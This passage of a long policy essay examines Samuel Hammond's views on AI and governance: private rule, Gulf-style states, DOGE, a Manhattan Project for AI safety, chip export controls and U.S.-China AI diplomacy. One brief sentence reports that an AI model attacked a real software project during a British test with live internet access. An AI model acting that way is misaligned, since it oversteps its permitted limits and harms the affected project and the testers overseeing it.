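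Docker objected that private rule is acceptable as long as people can leave. Walmart can restrict what its customers say in ways that a government can't, but those customers can go to Target. Hammond agreed and said the problem with the Chinese system is that people have only one option. He said Uber's passenger ratings are a kind of social credit score, and people accept them because a bad rating doesn't follow them everywhere.

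He then described how insurance markets tend to split when companies can tell safe customers from risky ones, because the safe customers leave for cheaper policies. AI could sort people this way in many other areas, until one-star passengers ride only with one-star drivers. This makes choice less reassuring, because competition protects the people companies want as customers, while someone every company has rated a bad risk can leave but has nowhere good to go. There may also be less competition than there seems. The sociologist Roger Burrows (2026) associates the spread of AI infrastructure with concentrated private ownership, and rival platforms that rent the same few models could end up with the same blind spots.

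Governments may also resist losing power. Littlejohn's *The Rise of Techno-feudalism* applies the term to the dispute in which Anthropic limited what the Department of War could do with Claude. The government responded with what Littlejohn calls an attempt at "corporate murder," which suggests it still has plenty of power over a company it wants to punish.

### Perfect enforcement, Estonia and Dubai

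On Forethought's *ForeCast* in February 2026, Hammond also worried about governments using AI too well. He argued that perfect enforcement of existing laws would be effectively totalitarian. Legislators wrote speeding laws, for example, knowing that police would miss most offenses, so someone who often drives a little too fast might pay one fine in several years. With a monitor in every car, the same driver could be fined every day under the same law.

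Estonia is his example of a government that modernized without going that way. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it had few old systems to replace, and its young officials had what Hammond calls a "hacker ethic." They built X-Road, a secure system through which agencies exchange records. As Hammond understands it, registering a birth starts a clock that later enrolls the child in school automatically. Private companies can build services on the same system. Docker took this as proof that institutional reform is possible. Hammond agreed, but said the hard part is reforming a government that has accumulated decades of systems and rules, which Estonia didn't have to do.

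His other model is the Gulf monarchies. He told Docker that they already live with something like abundance, with money from oil and almost unlimited labor from guest workers. On *ForeCast* he suggested that states might look more like Dubai than Denmark after AGI, and discussed whether twentieth-century social democracy was a technological aberration. A ruler with oil money doesn't need to tax citizens, and so has less reason to bargain with them. Other governments could end up in the same position if machines do most of the work.

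The comparison also shows who might be left out, because people with few political rights do the labor in Dubai. In a comment on Forethought's page, the listener who objected to Hammond's praise of the UAE quoted him saying that the country was fighting proxy wars in Africa. Hammond had cited the wars as evidence that the UAE promotes a more secular and liberal form of Islam. If the UAE is backing the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan, as the listener thinks probable, those wars are evidence against Hammond's model.

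Some dispute that liberal democracy depends so heavily on technology. In Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and a co-author argue that most standard arguments for markets and democracy still hold under transformative AI, and that several get stronger.

### What he would do about it

Hammond's main remedy is for government to adopt AI as fast as it can. He told Docker about a friend at the Federal Trade Commission who was reading 40,000 subpoenaed emails by hand, while the drug company's lawyers would soon have AI for such work. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, he said that members of Congress should be able to ask a model whether a thousand-page bill contains a "poison pill." Most of the congressional offices he talks to already use ChatGPT, against their own guidelines.

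He also wants stricter safety rules for the laboratories developing powerful AI and, at the same time, a "jubilee" on existing regulations in most other sectors. Giving drug regulators an AI assistant won't help much, he argues, if the law still requires the same three phases of trials. His worry about perfect enforcement is another reason to change old laws before automating their enforcement, since an agency that adopts AI first could fully enforce rules that made sense only when nobody could do so.

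Barcay, who had already complained that talk of a "package deal" neglects human choice, thought this sounded utopian. He reminded Hammond of his own warning, in "Ninety-five Theses on AI," that rapid technological change tends to produce utopian movements that end badly. Hammond answered that, unlike utopians, he doesn't think he knows how things will turn out. He favors experiments, quick feedback and tests that can fail safely. He compared this to a university that waits to see where students walk before laying paths.

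That is a sensible way to introduce AI tools, but the jubilee would repeal most of the rules in medicine or finance at once, which is the opposite of a small experiment and would be hard to reverse if patients or savers got hurt. Barcay also worried about putting a poorly understood technology at the center of government. Hammond accepted part of this and said that governments should follow companies closely rather than go first, because adopting a technology even a few years early can lock them into an inferior version.

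### The Trump wager and DOGE

In autumn 2024, Hammond argued to Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that the need for drastic reform was a reason to support Donald Trump. He presented Trump's unpredictability as an advantage, saying that people who expect things to go badly by default should want a president who might change course.

As an illustration, suppose a government needs a score of 60 to handle the arrival of AGI. If steady leadership reliably scores 50, it always fails, while an erratic president who is equally likely to score 30 or 70 succeeds half the time. But if steady leadership reliably scores 65, it always succeeds, and an erratic president who is equally likely to score 45 or 85 still succeeds only half the time. Labenz said that he didn't think the country was likely to be doomed, so he had much less reason to gamble on an erratic president.

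They also disagreed about whether Trump could produce the good outcome. Hammond described Republicans as a party driven by ideas and Democrats as a coalition of interest groups, a distinction he took from the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins. He credited Trump's first administration with Operation Warp Speed, which accelerated Covid vaccines, and said that a prepared second team would be more united. He argued that no rival can replace a failing federal agency the way Netflix replaced Blockbuster, so someone has to break it up from above.

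Labenz compared Trump to a tornado. A town may rebuild with a nicer main street, he said, but nobody would choose to go through the storm, least of all in a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. Hammond replied that he meant reforming agencies, not letting the state collapse. Labenz was unconvinced and said he would vote for Kamala Harris: "It sounds like chaos, when we need capabilities."

Hammond wrongly predicted that Trump would replace President Biden's executive order on AI but keep its requirement that developers report their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, and the replacement he signed three days later had no such requirement.

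By the Center for Humane Technology's June 2025 episode, Hammond was calling DOGE "a huge mixed bag." He still thought that reform on the necessary scale would take something like it, free of the usual political constraints. He said DOGE had targeted the foreign aid agency USAID first because Trump had ordered a pause on foreign aid, not because DOGE's staff opposed it. Meanwhile, a friend of his at the Department of Health and Human Services was working on the more basic problem that employees couldn't share files across the department.

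That defense undermines his original case. He had wanted a reformer free of politics, but he was now excusing DOGE's choice of target by saying it was carrying out the president's agenda. The file-sharing work is the kind of repair his theory calls for, but it doesn't obviously require a "bull in the china shop," as he described DOGE.

Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, told Reuters in November 2025 that DOGE no longer existed as a centralized body, eight months before its mandate was due to end. Three months later, Hammond again discussed on *ForeCast* how private institutions could take over state functions.

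## What does he want from a Manhattan Project and from competition with China?

Hammond expects private institutions to take over many of the government's jobs, but in 2023 he wanted the government to take on the new job of studying the most dangerous AI. He proposed this in his Politico article *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* and expanded on it a week later in a post for the Foundation for American Innovation.

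His economic argument is that safety research is a public good. A company that trains a large model only to study how it works pays the whole cost, while its competitors can learn just as much from the results. Companies therefore do too little of this work, especially interpretability, the study of what the circuits inside a neural network do. That research still had far to go when Hammond wrote his post, which notes that OpenAI had used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model. Only about 1,000 of the explanations accounted for at least 80 percent of what the neuron did. Government data centers could give thousands of outside researchers free computing power for such work.

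In the 2023 interview that The Cognitive Revolution reposted, Docker asked whether Apollo would be a better name, since the Manhattan Project built a bomb. Hammond said both projects came from a time when the government set a goal and let the people in charge decide how to reach it. He joked that under today's procurement rules, Lockheed Martin would build half an atom bomb in 20 years at five times the budget. He preferred the Manhattan name because some of the research he had in mind is dangerous.

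### A laboratory for dangerous models

Hammond wanted to compel the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture overseen by officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. The companies would share their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and pool their alignment research. He divided AI research into three tiers, like the safety levels of biology laboratories.

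| Tier | Kind of work | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Products and research based on existing models | Companies carry on as before |
| Orange | Models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 | Companies disclose their plans, accept tests and outside audits, and keep the model files private |
| Red | The largest training runs and deliberately risky experiments | Companies work only in secure government data centers, under official oversight |

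Wright titled one segment of his interview "Let a thousand GPT-4 (but not GPT-5) plug-ins bloom," and that split between GPT-4 and GPT-5 roughly matches the line between green and orange. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that an international agency enforce tiers like these. Hammond thought the United States should start domestically, because the idea for the International Atomic Energy Agency grew out of the original Manhattan Project.

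The simplest way to sort training runs is by how much compute they use, but Hammond acknowledged that a compute limit would have to fall whenever someone found a more efficient method. If better algorithms double the effect of compute every nine months, as he wrote in 2023, a limit set that year would have to fall to a sixteenth of its original level within three years to catch equally capable models.

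The venture would also need relief from antitrust law, since competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law even if their motive is safety. In his article, Hammond dismissed a pause in AI development as unrealistic. But he told Labenz in 2024 that companies already working together would find it much easier to stop together if a warning sign appeared.

Another benefit would be security. Hammond told Docker that bringing the companies' riskiest work under the Defense Department would force them to disclose it and, he hoped, protect it better. He noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said people should assume there were Chinese spies at all the major AI companies.

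Hammond also wanted the government to pay for training runs that no company could justify. In May 2023 he thought several billion dollars would buy an early look at what was coming. He put the cost of GPT-4 at no more than $200 million and that of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money. By the autumn he was asking Docker, "When's our first $200 billion training run?", which would cost a thousand times as much as GPT-4. He compared such a run to building a supercomputer, which shows what phones will be able to do in 20 years.

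Hammond's assumption that only governments could spend so much soon looked weaker. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centers over four years. Most of that computing power will serve customers, so Stargate is not the same as a $200 billion experiment, but the companies had access to far more money than he expected.

Docker worried that the research could cause the accident it was supposed to prevent, which would be "a tragic and ironic death for humanity." Hammond replied that AI models, unlike viruses, can't infect a researcher's lungs. He hoped an "air gap," meaning no connection to outside networks, would contain them much better than a biology lab contains a pathogen. He also argued that companies were already doing risky research in the open, so moving it to a secure site would make it safer.

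Events in 2026 support that last argument. Claude Mythos 5 was able to attack a real software project in the British test because the test ran with live internet access, and an air gap would have stopped the attack.

But air gaps can be crossed, as Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, did, probably on a USB drive. Hammond also accepts a small chance that the project would create a hostile superintelligence. If alignment is as hard as the pessimists think, he writes, either we are dead anyway or the project will produce solid evidence for shutting AI development down. This argument leaves out timing. If a government trains a model years before companies could afford to, the danger comes years earlier and alignment researchers have less time to prepare.

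### The 2025 restatement

In the Center for Humane Technology interview, Barcay mentioned Hammond's call for a "Manhattan Project for AI." Hammond corrected him, saying he had called for a Manhattan Project for AI *safety*. He said he had criticized the idea that the federal government should build AI itself at a "secret black site" with a five-gigawatt data center. He said that would be very dangerous and could even slow AI down, because companies move much faster than the Department of Defense.

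Hammond was right about the title and purpose of his article, and he never suggested that the government should replace the companies. But his 2023 plan was more like the secret site than he implied. Some of its data centers would have been top secret, and his post says he wanted the government "to pour resources into building models far more powerful" than companies could afford. The plan would also have barred companies from doing their largest training runs anywhere else. If government is too slow to build advanced AI, it is probably also too slow to host all the most advanced work. So Hammond changed his mind about where companies should train the most powerful models, though apparently not about whether safety research deserves public money.

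He already held part of this view in 2024, when he told Labenz in the election interview published by The Cognitive Revolution that a joint venture was "less a proposal" than something he considered almost inevitable. If a laboratory was about to develop superintelligence, he wanted a democratic government involved so that OpenAI could not become a rival to the state. He also called defense the only part of the US government free to work flexibly. That is consistent with his later complaint if the Defense Department is fast for a government but slow compared with technology companies. However, it would then be a poor choice to manage research that has to keep up with those companies.

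### Why he wants the United States to lead

Hammond's case for competing with China begins with the Arab Spring, when social media helped protesters bring down weak governments. He told Docker that China built up its internet firewall and digital surveillance after watching those revolts. That is partly wrong, because China had already blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009. He mainly argues that a government that controls "the pipes" is well prepared for powerful AI, since it can limit what people do with it. China's draft rules for language models, for example, banned using the models to undermine national unity.

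He also thinks the leader in AI could pull away from everyone else, as the United States pulled away from the Soviet Union, and then export its technology. Weaker states could use Chinese systems to watch their citizens with no regard for civil liberties. Hammond accepts that American companies would sell surveillance tools too, but he hopes their tools would have built-in privacy protections.

It isn't clear why a government that wants to spy on dissidents would buy the version that makes spying harder. Hammond partly answered this when he told Labenz that the United States could build its rules into the hardware. Chips could verify their own location or include a kill switch, and American services could compete with Huawei's networks in poorer countries. But some of those countries may not want to depend on equipment that Washington can turn off, and many Western governments have had a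 similar worry about Huawei.

Hammond wants to preserve the US lead with faster permits for power plants and data centers and export controls on the best chips. He told Labenz that energy would be the main bottleneck in the medium term and that China was adding coal plants and batteries quickly.

Raskin objected that AI is unlike other technologies that countries have raced to build. Engineers have to understand more about foundations to build a taller skyscraper, but developers can build a more powerful model without understanding it any better. The winner might therefore end up with something it can't control. Raskin thought countries should compete to strengthen their societies instead. Hammond disputed the premise because he thinks models have become easier to align. If he is wrong and the winner can't control its AI, its lead could be worthless or harmful.

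### The argument with Labenz over chips

Labenz began his case against an AI arms race by discussing the risk of nuclear war. He thought few people would put the risk of a catastrophic nuclear war below 0.1 percent a year. Even a 0.1 percent annual risk adds up to almost 10 percent over a century, and 0.5 percent a year adds up to 39 percent. He argued that an AI arms race would create a second danger of the same kind, which he called "mutually assured AI destruction."

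Hammond asked whether someone would have eventually built the atomic bomb anyway. Labenz thought perhaps not, because Germany hadn't been close and the Soviet Union had stolen the American design. He also thought that if anyone destroyed the world with AI in the near future, it was at least ten times as likely to be the United States as China.

Hammond wanted the United States to be the first to automate research, factories and services, and to spend some of the gains on better defenses. He said he was not imagining a single superintelligence that would impose American rule.

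Labenz then asked why China shouldn't have a productivity boom too, if that was the goal. He thought Beijing could only see the export controls as an attempt to hold China back. Supporters of the controls hoped to negotiate once America had a secure lead, but Labenz would rather start building trust now.

He also thought the controls could make AI more dangerous. China would eventually make its own chips, and if the United States cut it off from research too, it might develop a completely different kind of AI. Language models, for all their flaws, learn a good deal about human values from human writing, but a system trained mainly by reward might not. Labenz reminded Hammond that one of his own "Ninety-five Theses" said people had been too quick to dismiss the dangers of reinforcement learning.

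In reply, Hammond conceded that he would probably oppose the controls if he didn't expect AGI soon, because they are escalatory and easy to evade. But he thought AGI was only a few years away, so adding a year or two to the American lead could be decisive. Even if China stole an American model, he argued, it would need enormous numbers of chips to run enough copies to transform its economy. He also thought the controls would work whichever type of AI won out, since every likely type needs a lot of compute.

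He expected the controls, which applied to chips at roughly the level of Nvidia's H100, to hurt China more over time. By his figures, Nvidia made about half a million H100s in 2023 and would make 4 million in 2024, with better chips to follow. A fixed limit would therefore shut China out of a growing share of the world's computing power. It would also make smuggling more profitable, so he wanted more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls. He was less worried about Chinese manufacturers. The chipmaker SMIC had been trying to catch up since 2000 and seemed to him still at least a decade behind.

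Hammond also defended the controls as a way to keep American influence over technical standards, because the United States dominates cloud computing and chip design. This fits badly with his argument about buying time, because the United States can set rules through its hardware only for countries that use it, and a ban gives China a strong reason to stop using it. Labenz similarly said that the two countries would do better to stay on the same branch of the "tech tree."

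They also disagreed about what would anger Beijing. Hammond thought Chinese leaders resented lectures on human rights more than tariffs, so Trump could improve relations while "turning the screws" on trade. Labenz thought they were practical and could put up with some scolding at the United Nations if they had access to technology. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a better chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25 percent cut. Six months earlier, Hammond had still been telling the Center for Humane Technology's hosts that it was important to control exports of the best chips. By his reasoning, Trump, whom he had supported, was giving away part of the American lead.

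Near the end, Labenz said that advanced AI would make the world so strange that arguments about Chinese values would hardly matter. Hammond took this as support for his own view. He compared the situation to the Red Queen's race in Lewis Carroll, in which you have to run just to stay in place. But in such a race everyone runs harder and nobody gets ahead, which is a good description of what Labenz wanted to avoid. Labenz expected to eventually call for a halt until researchers understood the models better.

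### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Hammond went on *The Dynamist* with Dan Hendrycks, who wants to discourage the race by other means. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, reported that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had warned that a Manhattan Project approach to AI could backfire. In a paper published that March, the three propose that countries deter one another by threatening sabotage. If one country seemed close to a decisive advantage, its rivals would disrupt its AI projects, for example with cyberattacks on its data centers. Expecting this, no country would try to gain such an advantage.

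This works only if rivals can tell how far a project has got and can stop it without starting a war. Hammond had told Labenz that a secret government project would probably be visible from space because of the energy it needed. Satellites can spot large data centers this way, but not a better algorithm. An air-gapped site like the one Hammond proposed in 2023 would also be harder to reach with a cyberattack, which might tempt a frightened rival to use missiles.

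Hammond and Hendrycks both oppose a crash program to build superintelligence, and both want to restrict access to advanced chips. They differ most on the value of a lead. Hammond hopes an extra year or two will prove decisive, while Hendrycks argues that a lead that looks decisive invites an attack. Hammond could answer that the lead he wants is mostly economic. But Beijing would have to believe that, and the same data centers can serve both industry and the military.

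### Is there a race, and can anyone stop it?

Hammond thinks China would rather automate factories than race to build superintelligence. More recent evidence mostly supports him. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports an impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. But the post also says that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training," and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea."

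If Hammond is right about China, the United States has less reason to hurry toward superintelligence, and it is more realistic to think, as he does, that the few companies able to build it could agree not to. Labenz emphasized that most of those companies would be American. Hammond told him that he was "all for" diplomacy and joint research as long as China gave something in return. He also argued that the important treaties of the last century depended on American strength. Labenz answered that the United States was no longer strong enough to dictate terms.

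During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a meeting would take place by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "SI," for super intelligence, where China's State Council writes "AI."

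ChinaTechNews treats "SI" and "AI" as synonyms and explains that Trump dislikes the word "AI." But Hammond's November statement reserves "SI" for the most capable agents. If American officials used his definition, Beijing might count an accident with a simpler military system as an incident when Washington would not.

That October, the Foundation for American Innovation published an article, *The U.S.-China Hotline for Super Intelligence Is a Great Step Forward*. Its staff are free to disagree, so the title alone doesn't show what Hammond thinks. The hotline also doesn't settle his argument with Labenz, because although years of export controls had not made an agreement impossible, the agreement came after Trump had loosened the controls.

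The channel was still under development on November 12, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Eight days later, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. As jacquesthibs points out, China's record of their meeting adds little detail. That week, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival but did not call for slowing down.

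Trump has created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, write that the force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do, reportedly including how to handle AI incidents. It is advisory, whereas the project Hammond proposed in 2023 would have run its own data centers and forced companies to use them.
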